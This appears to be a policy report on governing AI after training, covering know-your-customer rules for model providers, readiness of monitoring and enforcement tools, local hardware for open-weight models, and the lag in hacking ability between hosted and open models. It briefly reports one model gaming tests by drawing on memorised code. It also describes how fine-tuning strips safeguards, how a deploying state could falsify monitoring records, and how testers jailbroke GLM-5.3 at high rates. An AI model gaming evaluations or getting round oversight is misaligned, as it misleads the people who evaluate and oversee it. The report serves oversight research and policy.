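The proposal would miss some foreigners as well as Americans. It counts anyone located in the United States as a US person, including foreign visitors, whereas the June 2026 order against Anthropic covered foreigners living there. If five foreign investors each held 20% of an American company, none would count as a beneficial owner without substantial control. A criminal who is an American citizen would pass once the provider had verified their identity and citizenship. The proposal has these limits because it was meant to stop foreign actors. A rule against dangerous uses of AI in general would have to cover Americans too, and would meet much stronger privacy objections.

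Light adaptation is a harder case because the proposal defines training as any process by which a model learns from data. Read literally, that includes fine-tuning an open-weight model on a few thousand examples. Whether a provider had to report such a run would depend on conditions the department never published. If those conditions were based on the computing power used, nearly all fine-tuning would fall below the reporting threshold. If they were based on the finished model's capabilities, a provider might have to report a small job on a powerful model, but the provider usually could not see which model the customer had loaded.

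The November chip rule narrows the gap for foreign clouds, since those that use controlled American chips may now lose access to the chips if they serve large Chinese customers. It does not cover a fraud gang in a country without an arms embargo. It also seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because no one exports those chips. For private clusters, sellers can check buyers only when they sell the hardware, unless governments require controls in the chips themselves.

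### Could the duty extend to companies that serve open-weight models?

Many people use open-weight models without handling the weights, by sending requests to a company that runs the models for them. Because that company processes each request and can refuse it, it is the closest equivalent to the provider of a hosted model and the obvious candidate for a wider KYC duty.

The 2024 definition would probably miss companies that sell access to ready-made models. It covers services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", and someone who sends questions to a ready-made model runs no software of their own. A service that lets customers upload their own modified models would be a borderline case. If the company were a customer of a larger cloud provider, that provider would check only the company, and only if it had foreign owners. The company would probably not count as a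 reseller either, because it sells answers rather than infrastructure.

The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act has a similar problem. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, points out that the bill covers customers who rent bare machines to train a model but not the same customers when they train on a managed platform. IAPS recommends a broader definition. Its concern is training, but lawmakers could also broaden the definition to include companies that serve models.

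Ansari thinks the cloud-intermediary argument also applies to the use of models, with a practical difference. Training customers are few, large and easy to identify, and they sign up for long jobs. Companies that run models for customers handle huge numbers of small requests, often generated by other software. That volume is a bigger obstacle to judging what each request is for than to identifying customers, which a company does once per account. The main burden of identity checks would fall on small accounts. A student who spends two dollars on an open-weight model would need to show a passport, or the rule would need a spending threshold. A few dangerous questions about biology could cost less than any sensible threshold, though a long hacking campaign might exceed it.

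Privacy is another difficulty. Ansari cites Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy hurdles that compute governance already faces in domestic law, and argues that they are greater for query monitoring, which intrudes on users more than monitoring each training run. A duty limited to identity and account records would intrude less, but it would not change the company's policy on harmful requests.

Someone who does not want to identify themselves to a company that serves models could also rent a bare machine, use a foreign service or run the model at home. Requiring companies that serve models to check identities would therefore work best if companies that rent out machines had to do the same. Together, the two rules could cover people who lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves. Their value depends on how many useful models still need rented machines.

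### How ready are the tools for oversight?

KYC is one of many ways to control AI while people use it. *Beyond Training* assesses twenty of them. Six monitor what a system does, for example by counting the tokens in each request or linking requests to an account. Seven verify that such records are true, and seven enforce limits with measures such as filters, caps on request rates and the power to switch off a deployment.

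Ansari rated each on a four-point scale: in production now, available in roughly two to three years, perhaps five to ten years of research away, or speculative. Ansari drew on academic papers and on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, AWS, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. That is reasonable agreement for a small sample.

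Fifteen of the twenty measures, including all seven enforcement measures, were based on technology already in commercial use. Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer still needed years of research. Using the energy consumption of individual requests for oversight was speculative.

The count of fifteen means only that at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. Account identification, for example, earned the top rating although Ansari says it falls short of full regulatory KYC.

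Ansari tested reliability against twelve types of adversary, with three levels of capability in each of four roles. The roles were the developer, the company or state that deploys the model, the user, and someone who fine-tunes it. Account identification was adequate against two of the twelve types, partly adequate against two and inadequate against two, and it did not apply to the other six. No mechanism was adequate against more than five.

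The tools worked against users of low to medium capability when the deployer cooperated, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that deployed the model itself. Such a state controls the machines that produce the records, so it can misreport which model is running or tamper with the proof. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards trained into a model, although measures outside the model, such as account checks, can remain in place.

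Ansari's readiness scores describe major commercial providers. Ansari did not rate consumer hardware separately, and treats local use as a limit on what the scores cover. On a laptop or private cluster, the user is also the deployer, so most of the fifteen measures would work only if users chose to apply them to themselves.

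## How capable a model can people run on their own hardware?

People who run models on their own laptop or private cluster can ignore nearly every control described so far, so it matters how capable those models can be. In late 2026, a good laptop can run a model that solves nearly half the tasks in a demanding programming test. The best open-weight models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and some need more than a thousand, which is far more than a phone, an ordinary laptop or a gaming card has.

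### Memory and speed

Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which for practical purposes are its weights. A computer can use a model quickly only if it holds those weights in fast memory. Since a byte has eight bits, the amount is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 16 GB of memory and fits on one gaming card. Z.ai's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* lists GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, at 744 billion parameters. At that size the model needs 372 GB, which requires a server or a workstation with several cards. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so that model needs 1,400 GB, which requires a cluster or a very large server.

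These figures are minimums. According to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*, the GLM-5.2 files contain 753 billion parameters, which adds about 5 GB to the minimum. Developers also tend to keep some parts of a model at 8 bits because rounding those parts further does more damage. The formula gives 13 GB at 4 bits for Inkling 2 Mini, a 26.4-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* lists the actual file, which mixes 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, at about 20 GB.

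Speed depends mainly on how fast the memory can deliver the weights. To write one token, the processor has to read every weight that takes part in computing it, which sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 use only a small share of their weights, the "active" parameters, for each token. The table assumes 4-bit weights and memory that delivers 1,000 GB per second, about as fast as the memory on Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card.

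| Model | Total parameters | Memory for weights | Active parameters per token | Read per token | Upper limit, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dense 32-billion model | 32 billion | 16 GB | 32 billion | 16 GB | 62 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 40 billion | 20 GB | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 104 billion | 52 GB | 19 |

GLM-5.2 could generate text almost as fast as a model with a twenty-third of its parameters if all of it fit in equally fast memory. A machine with several cards can exceed these limits because each card reads its share of the model at the same time, although the cards lose some time exchanging results.

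Software can also produce more than one token per pass through the weights. A small helper model predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Thinking Machines Lab includes such a helper with Inkling 2 Mini, according to merve's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). In Z.ai's tests of GLM-5.2, the average number of tokens accepted per check reached about 5.5. Memory traffic per token falls by less than a factor of 5.5 in models like GLM-5.2, because different tokens use different weights.

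Besides the weights, the machine needs working memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and a long document can fill a graphics card's memory. Developers have greatly reduced this memory use. PyTorchKR's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, reports that DeepSeek's September model keeps 890 bytes per token in fast memory, about 1/437 of what the company's first model needed in 2023. A 100,000-token document would therefore take less than 0.1 GB, compared with 39 GB at the 2023 rate, which is more than any gaming card holds.

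### Getting more from the same memory

The simplest way to shrink a model is quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers commonly train in 16-bit numbers, and at that precision GLM-5.2 takes up nearly 1,500 GB. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a 4-bit format groups weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block, which spreads the 16 values over the range the block needs. Z.ai publishes its GLM-5 models at 16 and 8 bits, and other people make the smaller copies.

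Moonshot went further with Kimi K3, training it with the rounding in place from supervised fine-tuning onwards so that the weights adjusted to it. This improves the 4-bit version, but Moonshot has already made the fourfold reduction in size. Anyone who wants a smaller Kimi K3 has to go below 4 bits, where rounding does more damage.

Unsloth publishes compressed copies of open models, including DeepSeek's October update to V4.1-Flash. The model has a main network of 552 billion parameters and a lookup table of another 196 billion. The table can stay on an ordinary solid-state drive because the model reads only a few of its rows per token. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, Unsloth estimates that the rest of the model needs about 305 GB of memory when compressed to 4 bits, 256 to 290 GB at 3 bits and 128 to 145 GB at 1 bit.

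Unsloth's larger 1-bit copy predicts the same most likely next token as the original 88.2% of the time. Many of the differences are probably harmless, such as a synonym, but a single wrong character can break a program. The copy Unsloth recommends for machines with 128 GB is even smaller, and leaves less than 6 GB for everything else the computer is doing.

The second technique, mixture-of-experts, explains why a model can have far more total parameters than active ones. The developer divides much of the network into parts called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and GLM-5.2 uses 8 of 256. The computer reads and computes less for each token, but it must still store every expert because the next token may need any of them.

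It does, however, make slower and cheaper memory usable. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes running the whole model, at the precision DeepSeek released, on a machine with one 24 GB gaming card. Most of the weights sat in main memory, and the software used 468 GiB (about 500 GB) of it. The model wrote a long piece of drawing code at 79 tokens per second and averaged 43 on 18 shorter requests. It took 197 seconds to begin answering when given a 128,000-token log.

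Axel Labs is developing this software for a product and gave no price for the machine. The test shows that a single gaming card can help run a very large model at a comfortable speed. It does not show that a gaming PC can do so, because the processor was a server chip and few home computers have close to 500 GB of memory. The wait would also matter to the network engineer, who may want to submit a lot of code at once.

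Distillation is the training of a small model on a large one's answers, which often include the large model's written-out reasoning. It changes what the small model learns rather than how the computer stores it. According to Epoch AI's data, in September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek then trained a Qwen model of the same size on the output of R1, its reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and by January 2025 the distilled model scored 62%.

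On MMLU-Pro, a broader test that depends more on knowledge, the distilled model gained only four points, from 70% to 74%. A plausible reason is that a small network can learn a method of reasoning more easily than it can store more facts. Two models from Thinking Machines Lab show a similar pattern. The Decoder reported that Inkling Small, with 276 billion parameters, scored 40 on an index of general ability, one point below a related model more than three times its size. It did worse than the larger model on factual knowledge and on tasks that take many steps with tools.

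Developers can also improve a model without changing its size. In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but much more training after the initial stage. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the score on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, rose from 46.2% to 66.9%, and the score on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai ran most of these tests itself, but SemiAnalysis reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis also placed GLM-5.3 level with Kimi K3 on its index. Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* describes it as striking that a model about a third of Kimi K3's size could match it.

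This is the most awkward of the four techniques for access control. Someone who bought a machine to run GLM-5.2 in June could download its successor a few months later and run it on the same hardware, with more than double the score on exploiting software. Rules based on chip counts or computing power would not capture this improvement.

The combined improvement is fast. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) cites a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of 51 open models on five standard tests, which found that the number of parameters needed for a given score halved about every three and a half months. That is roughly an elevenfold fall each year, close to the tenfold fall that Puri found with a different method. As with Puri's result, some of the apparent gain may come from models tuned to the tests.

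Osman, whose company helps people run AI on their own machines, predicts that a model running on one 32 GB gaming card will match GLM-5.2 by late 2027. Such a card can hold at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits, so the model would have to match GLM-5.2 with less than a twelfth of its parameters. At the pace in the study, that would take a little over a year, so Osman's forecast of about 18 months is plausible.

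### From phone to private cluster

The table sorts hardware by the memory it can give to a model, and names a current model that suits each level.

| Hardware | Memory available to the model | A model that suits it | Memory for its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | A few GB | VisionPsy2 (490 or 850 million parameters) | Under 0.5 GB at 4 bits |
| Laptop | Up to 32 GB, shared with other programs | Inkling 2 Mini (26.4 billion) | About 20 GB |
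| Gaming card | 24 to 32 GB | Qwen 3.6 (27 billion) | About 14 GB at 4 bits |
| Small workstation or top-end laptop | 128 to 256 GB | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compressed to between 1 and 3 bits | 122 to 234 GB, plus the table on a drive |
| Large workstation or single server | Several hundred GB | GLM-5.3 (753 billion) | About 377 GB at 4 bits |
| Private cluster | 1,400 GB or more | Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | About 1,400 GB |

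**Phones.** Local Model Watch's *VisionPsy2* (2026) describes two models that handle both images and text, which Tether AI Research released in December to run on the device itself. Phones can also run larger models. Osman told an audience that an iPhone can now run a model as good as GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in 2024, but did not name the model or the test. Epoch AI's figures partly support this claim. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, which needs about 2 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, against 49% for the original GPT-4o. On MMLU-Pro, it scored only 52%, against GPT-4o's 74%.

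**Laptops.** Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model solved 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, more than any other open-weight model with under 100 billion parameters. GLM-5.2, which came out five months earlier and has 28 times as many parameters, solved 46.2% in Z.ai's tests. On this one test, something like Osman's forecast has already come true. But the companies ran their tests separately, perhaps with different software around the model. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular tests. GLM-5.3 remains almost 19 points ahead of Inkling 2 Mini.

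Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers, and each token passes through the middle 12 three times, so the model does more computing with the same stored weights. Counting the repeats, it reads the equivalent of about 5.4 billion parameters per token, or 2.7 GB at 4 bits each. On a laptop whose memory delivers 120 GB per second, it could generate at most about 44 tokens per second, compared with about nine for a dense model of similar size.

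Gaming cards have less memory than many laptops but can read it several times faster, so they suit dense models. Osman runs Qwen 3.6 on an RTX 3090, a 2020 card with 24 GB of memory. In some coding tests this dense model beats Qwen 3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, although the larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. The engineer might do well with the smaller model for finding security holes in one program, but it would be a worse fit for a question that depends on obscure facts.

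**Workstations.** Unsloth expects its smallest copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to run on a 128 GB MacBook or on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. The 3-bit copy needs a 256 GB Mac Studio. Osman says running GLM-5.2 at 4 bits takes either a DGX Station, an under-desk machine from Nvidia, or a server with eight RTX PRO 6000 professional cards. GLM-5.3 needs the same. Either machine fits in an ordinary office, and a small company could own one without outsiders noticing.

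**Private clusters.** Dell lists Kimi K3 as compatible with its large XE9780 server with Nvidia B300 chips, so a single machine can apparently hold it. To serve it well, Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators, i-SCOOP reports. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) describes a newer model almost the same size as Kimi K3, with 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. mlx-community's *Inkling-mlx-2bit*, a 2-bit copy of a model with 975 billion parameters, is made for a smaller cluster of several Macs. Its weights would take up about 244 GB.

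The best open-weight models do not fit on any consumer device at the precision their developers chose. GLM-5.3 needs about 12 times the memory of the largest current gaming card, and Kimi K3 about 44 times. The compressed version of DeepSeek fits on a very expensive laptop, but it is a less faithful copy of the model.

### What the hardware costs

Prices change quickly, and the firmest figure dates from August 2025, when Epoch AI put the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, at under $2,500. Osman said in mid-2026 that the RTX 3090, by then almost six years old, was selling secondhand for more than its launch price, which suggests that buyers value its memory more than its speed. A server with eight professional cards costs tens of thousands of dollars, and one that can hold Kimi K3 probably costs hundreds of thousands.

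The price of memory matters most for the largest models. If it rose by $10 per gigabyte, the memory needed to hold a model with 32 billion parameters would cost $160 more. The increase would be about $3,700 for GLM-5.2 and $14,000 for Kimi K3, and a machine like the one Axel Labs tested would cost about $5,000 more. Expensive memory could keep the strongest open-weight models out of many small offices for a while, but it would do little to slow the spread of models that already fit on a laptop.

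## How much time does restricting access buy?

Companies that restrict a hosted model usually expect an open-weight model to match it eventually. Anthropic expected this in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing. Restrictions are most useful before an open-weight model catches up, so their value depends on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a hosted model and its first appearance in a model that people can download.

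The strongest open-weight models need a server or a cluster, so there are two lags to measure. The first is how long it takes any open-weight model to match a restricted capability, after which a company, criminal group or state with the right equipment could use it without supervision. The second is how long it takes a model that fits on consumer hardware, after which almost anyone could. The second lag is at least as long as the first, because the models people run on consumer hardware are also open-weight models.

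### General ability

Epoch AI tracks general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Epoch's estimate in October 2025 was three months.

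Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5, so the best hosted models had passed Kimi K2.6's level at least five months before it came out. The scores are uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, is wider than the 8-point gap. Converting points to months is also rough, because OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The change from three months to four is too small to show that open-weight models were falling behind.

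The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found a longer lag of six months for one model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers it controlled. It compared the model with American ones on tests of software engineering, science, mathematics and hacking. For the newest American models, it used versions without the providers' filters so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. It then combined the results using a statistical method that jointly estimates task difficulty and model ability.

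The lag also varies by skill. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested models on 60 photos of partly assembled IKEA furniture. The open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to *Open-weight models*, Epoch's list of its research on the subject.

### Hacking skills

The most detailed measurements concern cybersecurity. The UK's AISI published one in July 2026, based on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, while eight would normally require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI found that, at every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was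 five months older.

In the second test, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. AISI used only a few simulated networks, so it considers this lag of nearly seven months weaker evidence than the one from the short tasks. The networks also had no defenders, so the test provides little evidence about whether any of these models could break into a well-guarded company.

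AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills on par with those of Opus 4.6. Another study, which rated hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals, put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*.

Later figures do not continue the downward trend. In October 2026 Epoch found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber skills, matched the scores of the best hosted models from 6 to 7 months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight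 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular had seen hosted models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, about eight months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

### Consumer hardware

The best measurement of how far models on consumer hardware lag behind hosted models is now 16 months old. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared models that fit on a single top-end gaming card with earlier hosted models and found a lag of 6 to 12 months. It used GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

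EXAONE 4.0, a small model with 32 billion parameters that LG AI Research released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond and 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% and 52 seven months earlier, in December 2024. Epoch warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer because small models are tuned to tests.

Epoch has since published four more estimates of how far open-weight models trail, but none for consumer hardware. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Osman forecasts that a model running on one 32 GB card will match GLM-5.2 by late 2027. If CAISI is right that GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, that implies a lag of about two years. But Inkling 2 Mini, which runs on a laptop, already scores slightly higher than GLM-5.2 on one programming test. Inkling 2 Mini came out 11 months after GPT-5.2, so if that test were typical, the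 lag would still be within Epoch's range.

| Measurement | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General, four tests | Models that fit on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General, many tests | Best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, many tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
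| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture | Best available | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its July estimate did not show whether open-weight models could repeat the jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, but an answer came within weeks.

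ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well AI models can write exploits, code that uses software flaws to attack a system. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the repair, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns partial credit for crashing the program and more as it gets closer to taking full control.

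| Model | Available from | ExploitBench score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026, hosted | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026, open weights | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, open weights | 32% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026, open weights | 54.4% | Z.ai |

Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 was 24.4%, three points above CAISI's, so the two set-ups give similar results. Japan's AI Safety Institute also rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

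Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with its own model, Mythos Preview. Donweb's Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3* reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The 410 attempts would allow ten at each of the 41 flaws. If every attempt were independent, two equally good models would often differ by about ten successes by chance, so a difference of six does not show that Mythos Preview was better. However, 41 flaws in one program are a small sample of the software that attackers might target.

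Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described GLM-5.3 as the kind of model Glasswing was meant to prepare for. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call open weights dangerous, because it sells access to models that compete with Z.ai's. But the finding that a free rival nearly equals one of its most closely guarded models does little to promote its own products.

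By this measure, the restriction on Mythos Preview gained a little over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and nearly five before it released the weights. Epoch's index of cyber skills shows a longer lag of 6 to 7 months. One likely reason for the difference is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, so on that test alone there would be no lag. The lag seems to be shortest for the skills a developer specifically trains, and longer for attacks with many stages.

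GLM-5.3 needs a large workstation or a server. In September Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights take up 160 GB at 4 bits per parameter. In *a year to fix security*, a programmer writing on jyn.dev estimates that the hardware costs $5,000 to $15,000 and guesses that Flash is about as good at hacking as the full model or slightly worse, but had no test results for Flash. If that guess is right, by September an individual with savings could get hacking skill close to what Anthropic gave about 50 organisations in April.

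The best hosted models had improved by then. The same essay lists GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, at 100% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best model of April, so it was still several months behind the best hosted models.

### What distorts the measurements

Developers can tune a model to public tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% in CAISI's tests, half a point above Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The results differ partly because GPQA is too easy to separate strong models. But Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and on the private test CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

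Memorised code can have a similar effect. In separate tests, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on a memorised copy of the original code. Irregular saw hosted models do the same, so memorisation may not change the lag much. A real attacker could benefit from it when the target is well-known open-source software, but not when the code is private.

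These figures all understate the lag behind the systems inside the leading companies, because researchers count from the date a hosted model comes out. Its developer had the model before then, and some systems never come out. Epoch's data, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Defenders outside those companies gain little from the extra months unless the developer lets them use the model or fixes flaws for them.

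Distillation, or training on the answers of hosted models, could shorten the lag itself. If open-weight developers catch up mainly this way, restricting access to a hosted model would slow them down. If they catch up mainly through their own research, restricting access only keeps the model from misusers until they do. None of these measurements separates the effect of distillation from that of independent research.

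GLM-5.3 is some evidence that independent research matters, since Z.ai probably didn't have ordinary access to Mythos Preview and reports doing its own training. But GPT-5.5 was on public sale from 23 April, and Z.ai could have learned something from its answers.

How long one company can delay attackers also depends on its competitors. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. In CAISI's tests it scored higher on a set of 285 hacking challenges, 70.5% against 65.6%, although it was much weaker on ExploitBench. Anthropic's restriction could therefore delay attackers by months only if OpenAI's safeguards also held. If OpenAI had sold GPT-5.5 without safeguards, attackers would have had some of the same skills within weeks.

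Safeguards also affect the comparison. CAISI switched off the providers' filters to measure ability, but outsiders have to get past them. Anthropic's testers used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. An open-weight model may already be the most useful one available to an attacker who cannot get through a hosted model's filters, however far it lags in ability.

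### What defenders can do with the time

In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer". Toner argues that reaching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so controls cannot keep a dangerous capability scarce for good. But there is usually some warning, because the capability appears first in a few expensive models. Toner says governments and companies should use the time before it spreads to make society harder to harm. AISI makes the same argument for cybersecurity, and concludes from its own figures that defenders have only a short window.

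Cybersecurity should be the most favourable case, because defenders can use the new models to find flaws and repair them before attackers get similar ones. For a particular flaw, the buffer is long enough if

time to find it + time to write the fix + time to install the fix < lag

AI has greatly shortened the first step. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, or 30 a month, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Early access to the model accounts for only part of the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal credit to better techniques for steering models and filtering their results.

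Mozilla's engineers argue in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders now have a chance to win outright. Browser makers had long considered it unrealistic to eliminate exploitable flaws, so they tried to make attacks very expensive instead. For defenders to win, the supply of serious flaws must be limited, and fixes must reach users faster than new code adds flaws. Mozilla is well placed on both counts because it has a dedicated security team and controls its own updates.

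Many other software makers are slower to write fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, reported on the security firm VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 that the software's maintainers had been told about. Some maintainers may have repaired flaws without the ledger showing it, and they need time to act on recent reports. But GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than two months by then. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 would find the same flaws, but the maintainers can't count on it missing them.

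Installing fixes is the hardest step to speed up, and publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can read a fix before the updated browser reaches users. Turning a fix into an attack used to require rare expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do much of this work alone. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, it built working exploits for eight. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code.

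In October 2026 Epoch reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also turn Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

The adaptation buffer for this skill has therefore run out. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. That precaution protects them less if a model can work out the flaw from the fix. Early access also made a large number of fixes possible, which gives attackers more to study. Each fix still makes users safer once they install it, but the time they have to do so is now closer to days than to months.

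Some organisations cannot move that fast. The programmer at jyn.dev argues that installing fixes is now a bigger obstacle than finding flaws, because updating critical systems often requires an in-person visit or careful staging to avoid downtime. A repaired version of one operating system doesn't help a power company that runs an old version of another. Open models can also help defenders. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during an attack, and its head, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing such models, calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's point is strongest for organisations with skilled staff, since a small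 hospital may have nobody to run the model or install the fixes it recommends.

So far there is little sign of the harm these arguments predict. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. According to Donweb, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts a related point that sceptics made about Mythos Preview, which is that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking tests and its launch led to no catastrophe.

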